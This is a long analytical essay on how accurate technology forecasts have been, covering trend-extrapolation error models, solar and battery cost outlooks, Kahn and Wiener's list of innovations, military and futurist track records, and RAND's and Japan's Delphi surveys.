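A trend forecast is much more useful with an estimate of how wrong it might be. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived one from a simple model, the random walk with drift. In this model, the natural logarithm of cost, *y*, changes each year by a fixed amount *μ*, the drift, plus a random shock with mean zero and standard deviation *K*. The shocks are permanent, so after a bad year cost continues from its new level instead of returning to the old trend line.

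The derivation takes a few steps. After *t* years, the true value is today's *y*, plus *μt*, plus the sum of *t* shocks. The forecaster doesn't know *μ* and estimates it by averaging the last *m* yearly changes. The forecast is today's *y* plus *t* times that estimate. Subtracting one from the other leaves an error with two parts:

error = *t* × (true drift − estimated drift) + sum of *t* future shocks

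Each future shock has variance *K*², so their sum has variance *K*²*t*. An average of *m* changes has variance *K*²/*m*, and multiplying it by *t* multiplies its variance by *t*², which gives *K*²*t*²/*m*. Past shocks are independent of future ones, so the variances add up:

error variance = *K*²(*t* + *t*²/*m*)

Suppose *K* is 0.1 and a forecaster uses ten yearly changes to look ten years ahead. The variance is 0.01 × (10 + 100/10) = 0.2, and the standard error is its square root, about 0.45. This error is in logarithms, so it equals a factor of e^0.45, or about 1.6, in either direction. If cost has been falling with a drift of −0.10, the central forecast is 37 percent of today's cost, and the range within one standard error is about 24 to 58 percent. A *K* of 0.1 is realistic for such a technology, because Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improved faster had larger shocks,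 and their fitted line gives almost exactly 0.1 for a drift of −0.10.

The next table gives the same factor for other horizons and lengths of record, still with *K* at 0.1.

| Horizon | 5 past changes | 10 past changes | 30 past changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 10 years | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 20 years | 2.7 | 2.2 | 1.8 |

At short horizons, most of the forecast error comes from future shocks, so a longer record hardly helps. When the horizon is longer than the record, most of the error comes from misjudging the drift.

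The model also shows when a trend forecast should beat a forecast of no change. A no-change forecast avoids the error of estimating the drift but leaves out the drift itself, so its expected squared error is *K*²*t* + *μ*²*t*². This is larger than the trend forecast's at any horizon if |*μ*| is greater than *K*/√*m*. For solar modules, with a drift of −0.10 and a *K* of 0.15, six years of data are enough for the trend forecast to have the lower expected error. For primary aluminium, with a drift of −0.02 and a *K* of 0.08, predicting no change would be better until the record is about 17 years long.

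Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies, making 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each fitted to six years of data. Errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. This is probably because shocks are correlated from year to year, so a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. In the worked example, doubling the variance raises the factor from 1.6 to 1.9.

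To allow for these runs, the researchers added a parameter for how strongly one year's shock carries over to the next. They chose a value of 0.63 because it made the model match the errors well at nearly every horizon. Their estimate from the cost series themselves was about 0.25, which is too low to account for errors of that size. The series are too short to determine which value is right. The match is still some evidence for the model, since one value had to fit 20 horizons at once.

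The forecasts showed no significant bias up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress tended to be slightly slower than the trend, though few series are long enough to test this. The forecasts improved with more past data, up to the 16 yearly changes that the main test allowed, as one would expect if rates of improvement are fairly stable.

Farmer and Lafond used 33 yearly changes in solar module prices to forecast prices up to 2030. They started from the 2013 price of $0.82 per watt of capacity, and their figures imply a central forecast of about $0.15 in 2030. They estimated a roughly 5 percent chance that modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

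### Models against experts on the same costs

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) tested trends and experts on the same questions, which Mullins did not do. It covered six energy technologies that had both real cost data and expert elicitations (structured surveys in which specialists give a range of likely values). It then forecast costs for the same technologies with four models based on Moore's or Wright's law, using data up to various past years, and compared both sets of forecasts with actual costs in 2019. The longest horizon was ten years.

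The models' 5th-to-95th percentile ranges contained the 2019 cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. The models' central forecasts were also closer for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account from CMCC, the Italian climate research centre where one of the authors works.

Six technologies is a small sample. If the two methods were equally good and the technologies independent, a given method would still win at least five of the six comparisons about 11 percent of the time. The technologies were not independent, because the same policies and markets affected all of them. The authors warn against concluding that models beat experts in most cases. The experts also gave their forecasts before the outcomes were known, while the researchers ran the models afterwards. This difference matters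 less than it might, because Moore's and Wright's laws leave little room for adjusting the models to fit the outcomes.

A range from the 5th to the 95th percentile should contain the outcome nine times in ten, but the experts' ranges contained it much less often than the models' did. Experts' ranges for 2030 costs are also generally narrower than the models'. An expert who is too confident about cost could therefore improve by basing the width of the range on past forecast errors, even with the same central estimate.

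For five of the six technologies, the central forecasts from both methods were higher than the actual 2019 costs. Meng and colleagues think this was probably because widespread policies and market forces sped up progress across the whole energy sector. Extrapolating a trend cannot predict a change of this kind, and the experts did not predict this one either. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (2021) reports that wind power costs also fell far more in five years than experts had predicted in 2015. In a 2020 survey, experts expected costs in 2050 to be half of what experts had predicted in the earlier survey.

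### Solar power and the official outlooks

Solar power is the best-known case of official forecasts falling behind a measured trend. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (2022), Way, Ives and colleagues collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. Nine teams had produced them with integrated assessment models, the large simulations of economy and climate that inform international climate policy. The average projection was a fall of 2.6 percent a year, and none reached 6 percent. Costs actually fell by 15 percent a year.

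Over ten years, the average projection amounts to a 23 percent fall in cost, but the actual fall was about 80 percent. Extending the long-run decline in module prices, about 10 percent a year, would have given a fall of 65 percent. The resulting cost forecast would have been about 1.8 times too high, compared with 3.9 times for the average projection. The comparison is rough because modules are only one part of a solar power system.

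Many of these models contain Wright's law, so a lack of trend data does not explain the error. Way and colleagues trace it partly to limits that the modellers added by hand. Some set a minimum cost for solar, and real costs fell below one minimum after another. Others capped how fast solar could grow. The modellers added these limits because, without them, a model that plans with perfect foresight may build implausible amounts of whatever will become cheap. But both kinds of limit push the projection towards higher costs and slower growth.

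The modellers also call their results projections, not forecasts, because each depends on assumptions about policy. That is a fair defence of an individual scenario, but it is less convincing here because even the scenarios with the strongest climate policies and fastest innovation had costs well above the real ones.

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, made a similar error about solar installations. In the main scenario of its 2018 outlook, yearly installations declined to 90 gigawatts by 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). Instead of declining, they had reached 593 gigawatts by 2024, although the target year is still ahead.

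Gabriel Lopez, Dominik Keiner and Christian Breyer of LUT University scored the International Energy Agency's World Energy Outlooks from 1993 to 2022, and summarised the results in pv magazine's *IEA's World Energy Outlook systemically underestimates solar PV development* (2025). The agency's methods gave largely accurate forecasts of total energy demand, which changes slowly, but greatly underestimated renewable electricity. The largest underestimates were for solar power, a small part of the total that was growing exponentially. Lopez and colleagues have published much higher solar scenarios of their own, so they are not neutral judges, but installation figures support their findings.

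It is less clear why the agency kept making this error. *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* considers the idea that growth would stop without stronger policies, but existing policies had already produced a decade of growth, and the scenarios kept those policies in place. Another possibility is a built-in cap on the share of variable power sources, like the caps in the integrated assessment models.

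Solar forecasts for 2025 to 2030 will provide a new test. In October 2025, the IEA cut its forecast for renewables by 5 percent and expected about 3.6 terawatts of new solar capacity between 2025 and 2030, according to pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025). That averages 600 to 720 gigawatts a year, depending on whether 2025 counts, compared with nearly 600 in 2025. In pv magazine, Lopez and colleagues expected the market to reach 1,000 gigawatts a year during the same period.

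Batteries have followed a similar course. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition*, published in April 2025, compares the market with a database of 1,100 expert forecasts. Those forecasts put battery packs for electric trucks at about $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050, a price they reached in 2024. The paper recommends learning curves instead, and forecasts a price of $27 in 2050, based on a 28 percent fall with each doubling of production and output growth of 60 percent a year. But at those rates, the price would fall from $100 to $27 in four doublings, or about six years. The 2050 figure makes sense only if growth slows sharply, so much of the forecast depends on when that happens, which the cost curve does not predict.

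### Where extrapolation fails

Extrapolation needs a long data series, which new technologies don't have. Way and colleagues got reasonable hindcasts for solar, wind and batteries, but poor ones for electrolysers, the machines that make hydrogen from water. The electrolyser record was short and erratic, though the model did give suitably wide ranges for it. Even a good estimate of the learning rate is not enough. *The structure of technological learning*, a 2026 study of electrolysers, found that forecasts with the same learning rate differed materially depending on whether experience in one region or with one design lowered costs in other regions or for other designs.

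When a technology has a short cost record, forecasters can borrow learning rates from similar technologies. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a method in which experts rate how complex a design is and how much it must be customized for each site. Researchers then match those ratings to the learning rates of older technologies with similar features. Sievert and colleagues tried this in 2024 on solar modules, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, and their cost ranges overlapped with real costs by 83 to 100 percent. A wide enough range will overlap with almost any outcome, so this is weaker evidence than a close central forecast would be. Still, experts only have to rate features they can judge, rather than predict costs, and the rate of progress comes from base rates.

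Physical limits can also stop a trend, as Farmer and Lafond show with coal power. The price of coal has had no long-term trend in 150 years, and fuel makes up about 40 percent of the cost of coal-fired electricity. Unless coal gets cheaper, fuel costs limit how much better plants can reduce the total. A typical plant turns about a third of the fuel's energy into electricity, so even an extraordinary improvement to two thirds would only halve the fuel needed. By comparison, the cost of solar modules halves in about seven and a half years.

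The coal limit follows from measured efficiency and a century of prices. Modellers had no such basis for the floors they set under solar costs, and Way and colleagues know of no evidence for them. A forecaster who suspects a limit should be able to state its cause and level.

Selection is a more serious problem for the hindcasting studies. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and removed 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear power, which had become more expensive. They based this choice on each technology's whole record, which a forecaster in the past could not have done. The database was already selective, because it came largely from published experience curves, and researchers seldom publish a curve for a product that never got cheaper. Way and colleagues write that inflation-adjusted costs have stayed roughly constant for the vast majority of technologies.

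The lack of data on technologies that never entered the database weakens some conclusions more than others. The random-walk rule could probably have handled technologies whose costs stayed flat, since it predicts little change for them. Farmer and Lafond also found that their errors grew in much the same way when they dropped half of the technologies at random, but that check cannot account for the ones missing from the database. The studies support the claim that a technology with a long record of falling costs will probably keep getting cheaper, but they provide much less evidence about whether a new technology's costs will start to fall.

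Choosing where a trend begins raises a similar difficulty. *From Sputnik to Starship* (2026) applies Wright's law to rocket launches and finds that progress sped up around 2010. Its central scenario uses the growth in payloads since then and projects that the cost of putting a kilogram into orbit will fall from about $3,800 to $300 by 2040. The paper supports the choice of 2010 with a statistical test and also tries growth rates from longer and shorter periods. But a forecaster using the same method in 2009 would have extended the slower trend.

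Extrapolating a technology's cost does not predict how much people will use it. In an appendix to their paper, Farmer and Lafond extrapolated the growth of solar energy instead of its price. Solar supplied about 0.22 percent of the world's energy and had grown by 42.5 percent a year for three decades, while total energy use grew by 2.6 percent a year. If both trends continued, solar would reach 20 percent of all energy in 2027.

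That will not happen. Carbon Brief's *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030, IEA data reveals* gives IEA figures which imply that all low-carbon sources, including nuclear power, supplied about 16 percent of the world's energy at the time of the agency's 2024 outlook and would supply about 22 percent in 2030. The exponential trend was far too high for solar power, although the agency's own forecasts had been far too low. Farmer and Lafond had warned that production departs from exponential growth more readily than cost does, and that the same method would have badly overestimated nuclear power in 1980. They gave this extrapolation no error range because they had no tested formula for one.

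A technology's use is harder to extrapolate because it eventually saturates and depends on factors outside the technology. *Probabilities of reaching required diffusion of granular energy technologies in European countries* (2025) points to non-technical factors that vary by country, even for standard products such as solar panels and heat pumps. Employment is even less directly tied to the technology, because driverless trucks, for example, could replace drivers but also lead people to send more freight by making it cheaper.

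## Scenario books and long-range essays on technology

Many questions about future technology have no data series to extend, so people have answered them with scenarios, lists and essays. One of the best-known examples is *The Year 2000* (1967), by Anthony Wiener and Herman Kahn, a military strategist who co-founded the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation. Only part of the book consists of forecasts that a scorer can mark right or wrong.

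### What a scenario commits its authors to

Most of *The Year 2000* explores possible futures. Kahn and Wiener described a "surprise-free" world in which current trends continue, and several variations on it. They did not expect this world to arrive, and wrote that a surprise-free projection could have less than one chance in a hundred of coming true and still be more likely than any other single future. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, collected passages like this and concluded that it would be unfair to call Kahn and Wiener poor forecasters because the real 2000 looked different.

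Arithmetic supports that view. If a scenario combines ten independent developments, each 80 percent likely, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent, and every added detail lowers it further. A scorer therefore has to check the scenario's dated events one by one, as the Tauri Group's analysts did when they found that 30 percent of scenario forecasts were correctly timed. A set of exploratory scenarios allows only a weaker test, whether the future resembled any of them, and authors can pass it by making the set wide enough.

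Kahn and Wiener gave their lists of predictions a deadline and rough probabilities, which most old forecasts lack. They named 100 technical innovations as "very likely" by 2000, and another 25 as less likely, with odds between one to five and five to one. They also listed ten radical possibilities that they did not expect by 2000, if ever.

### Which scenario is the world following?

*The Limits to Growth* (1972) is harder to classify because its scenarios come from a model, World3. The model links population, industrial output, food, services, natural resources and pollution, according to the Club of Rome's *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse* (2021). The book reports runs under different assumptions and concludes that if the world kept pursuing economic growth, food production, industrial output and eventually population would decline before 2100.

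Graham Turner later compared the scenarios with real data and found that the data were closest to a scenario ending in collapse. Herrington (2021), in *Update to limits to growth*, tested four scenarios and found that two fitted best. Growth stops in both within about a decade of Herrington's study, but only one then shows a collapse, caused by pollution. The scenario with the smallest declines fitted worst. However, Herrington reported that the differences in fit were "rarely big and sometimes insignificant".

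When people say that the world is "tracking" a scenario, they mean that the measured series have stayed close to its curves so far. This is weak evidence about what comes next, because two scenarios can fit 50 years of growth equally well. The scenarios differ most after growth stops, and Herrington's data end before that point. Choosing the best-fitting of several scenarios in hindsight also makes the model look more accurate than a single forecast published in 1972 would have been.

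Nebel and colleagues (2023), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, adjusted the inputs of a 2005 version of World3 until its output matched historical data better. The adjusted model still produces overshoot and collapse in the coming decade, but most variables peak higher and a few years later. This shows that the collapse does not depend on the original inputs. The closer match is not evidence that the model predicted the past 50 years, because the researchers used data from those years to tune it.

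The turning points will be a much better test of the model. According to the website Resilience, the model has industrial output starting to fall in the mid-2020s and population in the mid-2030s. Recalibrating the model so that the peaks come later also postpones the test, so researchers would have to choose the inputs now and not change them.

### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, scored the list of "very likely" innovations. Eight experts with industrial and academic backgrounds independently rated each innovation from 1 to 5, where 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 a good one that had come true, 3 not yet, 4 wrong, and 5 absurd. About 45 percent of the innovations had an average rating of 2 or lower, which counted as accurate.

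The highest-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication, the pervasive use of computers in business, and satellite broadcasts direct to homes. The lowest-rated included human hibernation for months or years and mining with nuclear explosives.

An unremarkable forecast that came true needed a nearly unanimous panel to pass. If seven experts rated it 2 and the eighth rated it 3, for "not yet", the average was 2.125 and the forecast failed. Only a 1 from another expert could offset the 3, and the scale reserved that rating for remarkable predictions. The strict pass mark probably did not change the overall result much, though. The futurist Andy Hines, a former colleague of Albright's, went through the list alone and judged that 49 percent of the innovations had clearly occurred by the turn of the century and another 25 percent were close.

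It is hard to say whether 45 percent is good because, as Muehlhauser points out, nobody polled other experts in 1967 on the same innovations for comparison. Many of the forecasts were also ambiguous. The experts disagreed most about items such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit", which almost any new exercise programme could satisfy.

Kahn and Wiener's confidence is easier to judge. They wrote that they would "probably agree" with about 90 to 95 percent of the estimates on their list of 100 "very likely" innovations. Muehlhauser takes this to mean they expected 90 to 95 of the innovations to happen. Their list of less likely innovations supports this reading, because it includes odds as high as five to one, or 83 percent, and the "very likely" innovations should have higher odds than that. By comparison, untrained people who say they are 90 percent sure of an answer to a fairly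 hard general-knowledge question are right 70 to 80 percent of the time.

This overconfidence leads to a poor Brier score. Giving every innovation a 90 percent chance when 45 percent of them happen yields 0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81 = 0.45, far worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50 percent. Muehlhauser also considers a more lenient reading, in which the authors meant only that most of the innovations had a "great likelihood" of happening, perhaps 65 to 90 percent. Even at 65 percent, the score would be 0.29, still worse than 0.25.

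### Military technology for 2020

Kott and Perconti found a much higher success rate among 81 military forecasts for 2020. The forecasts came from five sources: a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book by the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon, writings from a US Army planning project, and a novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists rated the forecasts from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), skipping any outside their expertise. When the scientists disagreed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing rating, giving extra weight to those who knew the field best.

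A forecast counted as entirely true if a working system had passed its tests, was on sale, or was in use, even experimentally, in any technologically developed country. The table shows how the result depends on the definition of accuracy. The percentages in the middle two rows are calculated from the study's counts.

| Definition of accuracy | All 81 statements | Information technologies (38) | Physical technologies (43) |
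|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 76% | 87% | 65% |
| Rated at least half true | 81% | 95% | 70% |
| Rated more than half true | 73% | 84% | 63% |
| Still a promising direction for research | 89% | not given | not given |

In 2025, the same two authors summarised the study for the NATO Defense College in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, putting accuracy at "76% or better" depending on the definition. Counting only forecasts rated more than half true as accurate gives a slightly lower figure. The 89 percent does not really measure forecasting accuracy, because a technology can remain a promising research subject for decades without ever working.

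Partial credit explains little of the high score. Only ten statements received a final rating between 0 and 1, and the counts imply that at least 56 of the 81, or 69 percent, were entirely true. The definition of "true" probably explains much more. For example, a forecast that a vehicle would run on a hydrogen fuel cell counted as true if one prototype existed anywhere in the world. Kott and Perconti ignored how widely armies used a technology, with good reason, because that depends on wars and budgets. Their result is therefore about capability, and it is little evidence of whether forecasters can predict adoption.

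Many of the statements were also easy to get right. One was that computers would be widely used on the battlefield, and another was that satellites and "platforms like JSTARS", a radar aircraft that already existed, would track enemy forces. Some statements nearly contradicted each other, so one of them was almost certain to be right. The novel had an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft, while O'Hanlon's book said that such guns would not be available on ground or air platforms.

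Kott and Perconti changed "it is possible" to "will", which worked against the forecasters when a technology never arrived, because a cautious statement then counted as a failure. The same change gave full credit to cautious statements that came true, although the forecasters had committed themselves to very little. The study also left out vague statements and did not count important technologies that all five sources had missed.

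Hines's marking of Kahn and Wiener's list shows roughly how much leniency can raise a score. Counting his near misses as successes would lift theirs from 49 to 74 percent, about the same as the military forecasts. Nobody can say how much of the military forecasts' lead over other collections is real until the 81 statements are rated again under a stricter rule. Kott and Perconti's comparison with the Tauri Group's 14 percent is certainly misleading, because under that group's rule a 1996 forecast for 2020 would have failed if the technology had arrived before 2013.

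### Why forecasts about computing did better

The gap between information and physical technologies is more reliable than the overall score, because the same raters applied the same rules to both kinds of technology. A gap this large would be unlikely to arise by chance, with a probability of 0.004 if a forecast succeeds when at least half true and 0.035 if it must be more than half true. The older list shows a similar gap. Albright divided its 100 innovations into nine fields, including aerospace, materials, health and defence. About 80 percent of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, against half or less in every other field. Each field had only about 11 forecasts on average, so the 80 percent is imprecise, but the military study found the same pattern with different forecasters and judges.

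Albright attributes the pattern to sustained trends. By 1967, computing and communication technologies were visibly becoming more capable and cheaper. Lower costs let more people experiment with the technology, and their inventions kept the trend going. Albright advises forecasters to look for other technologies with similar trends.

However, a forecaster in 1967 could not know which trends would last. In *Future Shock* (1970), Alvin Toffler listed the rising speed of travel, from 100 miles an hour in the 1880s to 800 by 1958, among the trends that would transform society. Passengers do not travel faster today than they did then. Albright's explanation is therefore more convincing as an account of why the computing forecasts succeeded than as a rule for predicting which technology will next improve as computing did.

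A steady trend also does not guarantee accurate forecasts. Kott (2019), in *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past*, describes a trend in weapons fired directly at a target, from longbows to tanks. The energy they can deliver per second, relative to their weight, has doubled about every 15 years since the 1830s. Yet forecasts about line-of-sight weapons, the category closest to this trend, had the lowest average rating in the military study, at 50 percent. Many of those forecasts concerned new kinds of weapon, such as lasers and electromagnetic guns, and a trend in delivered energy does not show which of these weapons will work.

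As with the Tauri Group's forecasts, the speed of progress probably matters too, because the same error about required performance makes a forecast wrong by fewer years when a technology improves quickly. If an invention needs ten times the performance that forecasters expected, it arrives less than seven years late when performance doubles every two years, but about 50 years late when it doubles every 15.

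Broad wording may also have helped. "Pervasive business use of computers" does not specify a type of computer or a task, so many different futures would have made it true. Hibernation for months is a specific achievement, so fewer outcomes would have counted.

### Karnofsky's and Luu's verdicts

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century for humanity. Sceptics doubted this, so he wanted to know how well thoughtful people had predicted the distant future. He commissioned Arb Research, a consultancy, to score predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they are famous for their fiction, so their fame does not depend on having predicted well. Arb searched about a third of their non-fiction for predictions involving technology. The table shows the results for predictions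 made 30 years or more ahead, taken from *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (Karnofsky, 2022). The last column is calculated from the counts.

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Success rate without the ambiguous | Success rate if they count as misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

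Karnofsky judged Asimov's predictions impressive, Clarke's fairly solid and Heinlein's poor, and called the overall record "fine". In 1964, Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would read documents on their phone screens. But he also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky thinks interesting predictions, including Kahn and Wiener's, tend to come true 40 to 50 percent of the time. He agrees that past forecasters were overconfident, but doesn't think this means they had nothing useful to say.

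In Arb's data, excluding ambiguous cases, 51 percent of the three writers' predictions about what technology could do were right, compared with 35 percent of their predictions about how it would interact with the economy or culture. Each writer did worse on the second kind. *Futurism's Track Record*, a forum post based on wide reading and not a systematic count, gives a similar impression that futurists have judged what is feasible much better than its long-term social consequences.

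Karnofsky relies on difficulty ratings that Arb assigned, from 1 to 5, to show that the successes were not trivial. These ratings are doubtful, because one would expect difficult predictions to be right less often, yet Clarke was right on 58 percent of his difficult predictions and only 45 percent of the others, and Asimov also did slightly better on the difficult ones. The scorers already knew the outcomes, and their top grade was defined as "prescient", a natural word for a prediction that came true. Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb usually filled in the writer's average horizon, and the results are weak evidence about timing.

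The programmer Dan Luu reached a much harsher verdict, which the forum post *Dan Luu on futurist predictions* quotes and discusses. He started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists to avoid choosing people by their success. Several had made predictions too vague or too distant to score. Among those with enough clear predictions, Patrick Dixon did best, with 10 percent correct, and the physicist Michio Kaku got 3 percent right.

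Luu counts near misses as misses, but this explains only a small part of the disagreement with Arb. Applying the same rule to Arb's data lowers the three writers' combined success rate from 44 to 37 percent. Luu also reads predictions more literally and rejects some that Arb marked as right, such as statements that something "may well" happen. The two assessments cover almost entirely different people, and the professional futurists may have made bolder or more specific claims than the novelists.

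The inventor Ray Kurzweil is the only person whom both Luu and Karnofsky assessed. Luu marked 4 of 59 predictions (7 percent) correct. Karnofsky relied on other people's scoring of predictions Kurzweil made in 1999 and called the record "mediocre" to "fine". About as many of the predictions for 2009 were true or weakly true as were false or weakly false. Among the predictions for 2019, the false ones outnumbered the true ones by almost three to one.

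The success rate in the 2019 scoring depends heavily on the counting rule. Counting "weakly true" as true gives a generous rate of just over a quarter of the clear verdicts. Luu instead averaged the ratings for each of the 105 predictions, on a scale from 1 (true) to 5 (false), and found that only three rounded to "true", while 32 rounded to "false" and the other 70 fell in between. A success rate of 3 percent is too harsh, because an average close to either end requires raters to agree almost completely.

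Individual judgements are also open to dispute. A reader of Karnofsky's post pointed out that Arb marked Heinlein wrong for writing in 1949 that space travel would come "not fifty years from now, but much sooner". The first person reached space 12 years later, so the prediction failed only if "space travel" means more than that. Spicer's *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* used language models to extract and score the predictions in one Asimov article. Ten of these matched predictions that Arb had scored. The models gave seven of the ten the same score as Arb, and were generally harsher.

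Luu also gives examples of forecasters misusing trends. In 2001, Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year annually and would be rising by more than a year annually within a decade. It was actually rising by about 0.3 years annually worldwide and 0.2 in the United States, with no sign of acceleration. Dixon was roughly right that phone lines would get cheaper, but wrongly concluded that homes would have many of them by 2005.

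For contrast, Luu looked at people with better records. The software engineer Steve Yegge got about half of nine predictions from 2004 right, and Microsoft executives wrote memos in the 1990s that described the future of the internet well, although without dates precise enough to score. Luu attributes their success to detailed knowledge of their field and a willingness to examine past mistakes. Luu chose them from memory because they had been right, and acknowledges that this may bias the comparison. Equally knowledgeable people whose predictions failed would be much less likely to come to mind. The economist Bryan Caplan has an even better record. He won all 23 of his settled bets, but mostly by betting against other people's dramatic predictions. That method is accurate, but it cannot identify a major change before it is already likely.

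## Expert panels and the choice of experts

Asimov and Clarke also took part in a 1964 study at RAND, one of the best-known attempts to pool expert opinion about the future. A panel has an advantage over a single writer because its members know different things and some of their errors cancel out. But people who meet in person also influence each other for bad reasons. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) lists the usual problems: a forceful member sways the others, irrelevant information affects the result, and members put agreement ahead of analysis.

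RAND developed the Delphi method to avoid these problems by having experts answer anonymously and revise their answers repeatedly. After each round, an organiser sends everyone a summary of the answers and the reasons for them. The process ends after a set number of rounds, or once the experts agree or their answers stop changing. The group's forecast is usually the median answer.

### RAND's panels of 1964

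*Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) describes six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, war prevention and weapons. Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Just over half of these respondents were RAND staff or consultants. The largest groups were engineers (20), physical scientists (17), mathematicians and logicians (14) and economists (12).

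Each panel received four questionnaires, about two months apart. In the first, the experts suggested ideas. The science panel, for example, named inventions they considered both urgently needed and feasible within 50 years, and the organisers condensed the answers into 49 items. In the second, the experts divided 100 percent among future periods according to how likely they thought each item was to arrive in each period. Gordon and Helmer then worked out the year by which each expert gave the item a 50 percent chance of arriving, and took the median of those years. In the third, the organisers reported where the panel roughly agreed, asked anyone who strongly disagreed to explain why, and repeated some of the disputed items. In the fourth, the experts saw the majority view beside the minority's reasons and gave their final dates.

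For one item, the organisers first asked the automation panel when computers would become the most significant intelligence on earth, and at least a quarter of the panel answered "never". The organisers then asked instead about a machine that "comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150". The median answer was 1995, and the middle half of the answers ran from 1985 to 2025. For the final round, they explained that the machine only had to respond to printed questions in English, perhaps with diagrams. The median moved to 1990, and the middle half narrowed to 1984–2000.

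Across all the repeated questions, the range of years spanned by the middle half of the answers typically shrank to five eighths of its initial width. It is unclear how much of this came from experts learning from each other, because the organisers had reworded many of the questions and the panels kept changing. In the automation panel, 42 percent of participants answered only one of the four questionnaires, and 15 percent answered all four.

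### How the automation forecasts fared

No machine could pass the IQ test by 1990 or 2000. Systems that can read such questions and diagrams arrived with the language models of the 2020s, more than 30 years after the median date. The forecast is clearer than later evaluations make it look. Muehlhauser used the line about "high-IQ machines" as an example of vagueness, but that line comes from Gordon and Helmer's summary of the world in 2000. He asked whether a machine that could only do IQ tests would count, which the questionnaire had already settled.

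The panel also expected an "automatic language translator" with "correct grammar". The report lists its automation forecasts by median date, which puts this one between 1974 and 1979. Bauman (2020), in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, RAND's look back at the study, counts translators among the predictions that came true. Translators did arrive, but free online ones appeared only in the late 1990s, and their grammar was often poor until the mid-2010s, about 40 years after the panel's date.

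The forecast closest to today's worries was that automating offices and services would lead to "displacement of 25% of current work force", also between 1974 and 1979. Displacement on that scale did not happen. American employment grew by more than a third between 1964 and 1979, although some people lost office jobs to machines. Almost all the panel thought unemployment from automation was a very serious problem, and on average they considered a law shortening the working week by 20 percent moderately to highly probable. The standard American week is still 40 hours. One respondent wrote that there was "no relation between level of technology and level of employment", but written comments did not affect the panel's median.

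Gordon and Helmer's data also allow a rough test of calibration, which is rare for forecasts of this age. Three of the panels, including the one on automation, gave both the year by which they thought an event had an even chance of happening and the year by which they were 90 percent sure of it. The 90 percent date was typically 1.8 times as far away, so an event with an even chance by 1984 would be 90 percent likely by 2000. Mullins found that only a third of the study's forecasts had come true by 2018. Three quarters of the forecasts had horizons of 35 years or less, and most of these were past their 90 percent dates by then. Even if every forecast that came true was in this group, fewer than half of the group had come true. So the panels were badly overconfident, much as Kahn and Wiener were three years later.

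The panel's median forecast for world population in 2000 was 5.1 billion, and the actual figure was about 6.1 billion. Population was about 3.1 billion in 1963 and growing by roughly 2 percent a year. Continuing that trend would have given a much closer forecast of 6.4 billion. Gordon and Helmer noticed at the time that their experts were well below the trend. The experts were right that growth would slow, but they expected it too soon. The trend had lost its advantage by 2020, for which it gives 9.6 billion, while the actual figure was 7.8 billion.

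### Japan's surveys

The Japanese government has run a Delphi survey of science and technology about every five years since 1971, the longest record of its kind. In each survey, between 1,300 and 2,500 respondents assess hundreds of topics over two rounds, looking about 30 years ahead. In the table, the number of topics comes from Yokoo's *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (2011), and their status about 20 years later comes from the Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011).

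| Survey | Topics | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 644 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 1977 | 656 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 1982 | 800 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| 1987 | 1,071 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| 1992 | 1,149 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

Yokoo estimates that about 70 percent of topics overall had been at least partly realised by the end of 2009. Most of these were only partly realised, at least at the 20-year mark, when the share fully realised ranged from 28 percent down to 10 percent. "Partly realised" is a generous category that includes topics for which only some of the contents had come about, or which had come about only from some points of view. For example, the 1992 survey forecast artificial intelligence that mimics the brain's thought processes for 2017, and the assessors marked it as partly realised in 2009.

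Groups of experts made these judgements, and experts may be lenient towards their own fields. A later review of the 1990s surveys used a stricter procedure. According to the Institute for Future Engineering's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023), researchers looked for published evidence that a topic had been realised, and when they could not judge a topic objectively, they sent questionnaires to experts.

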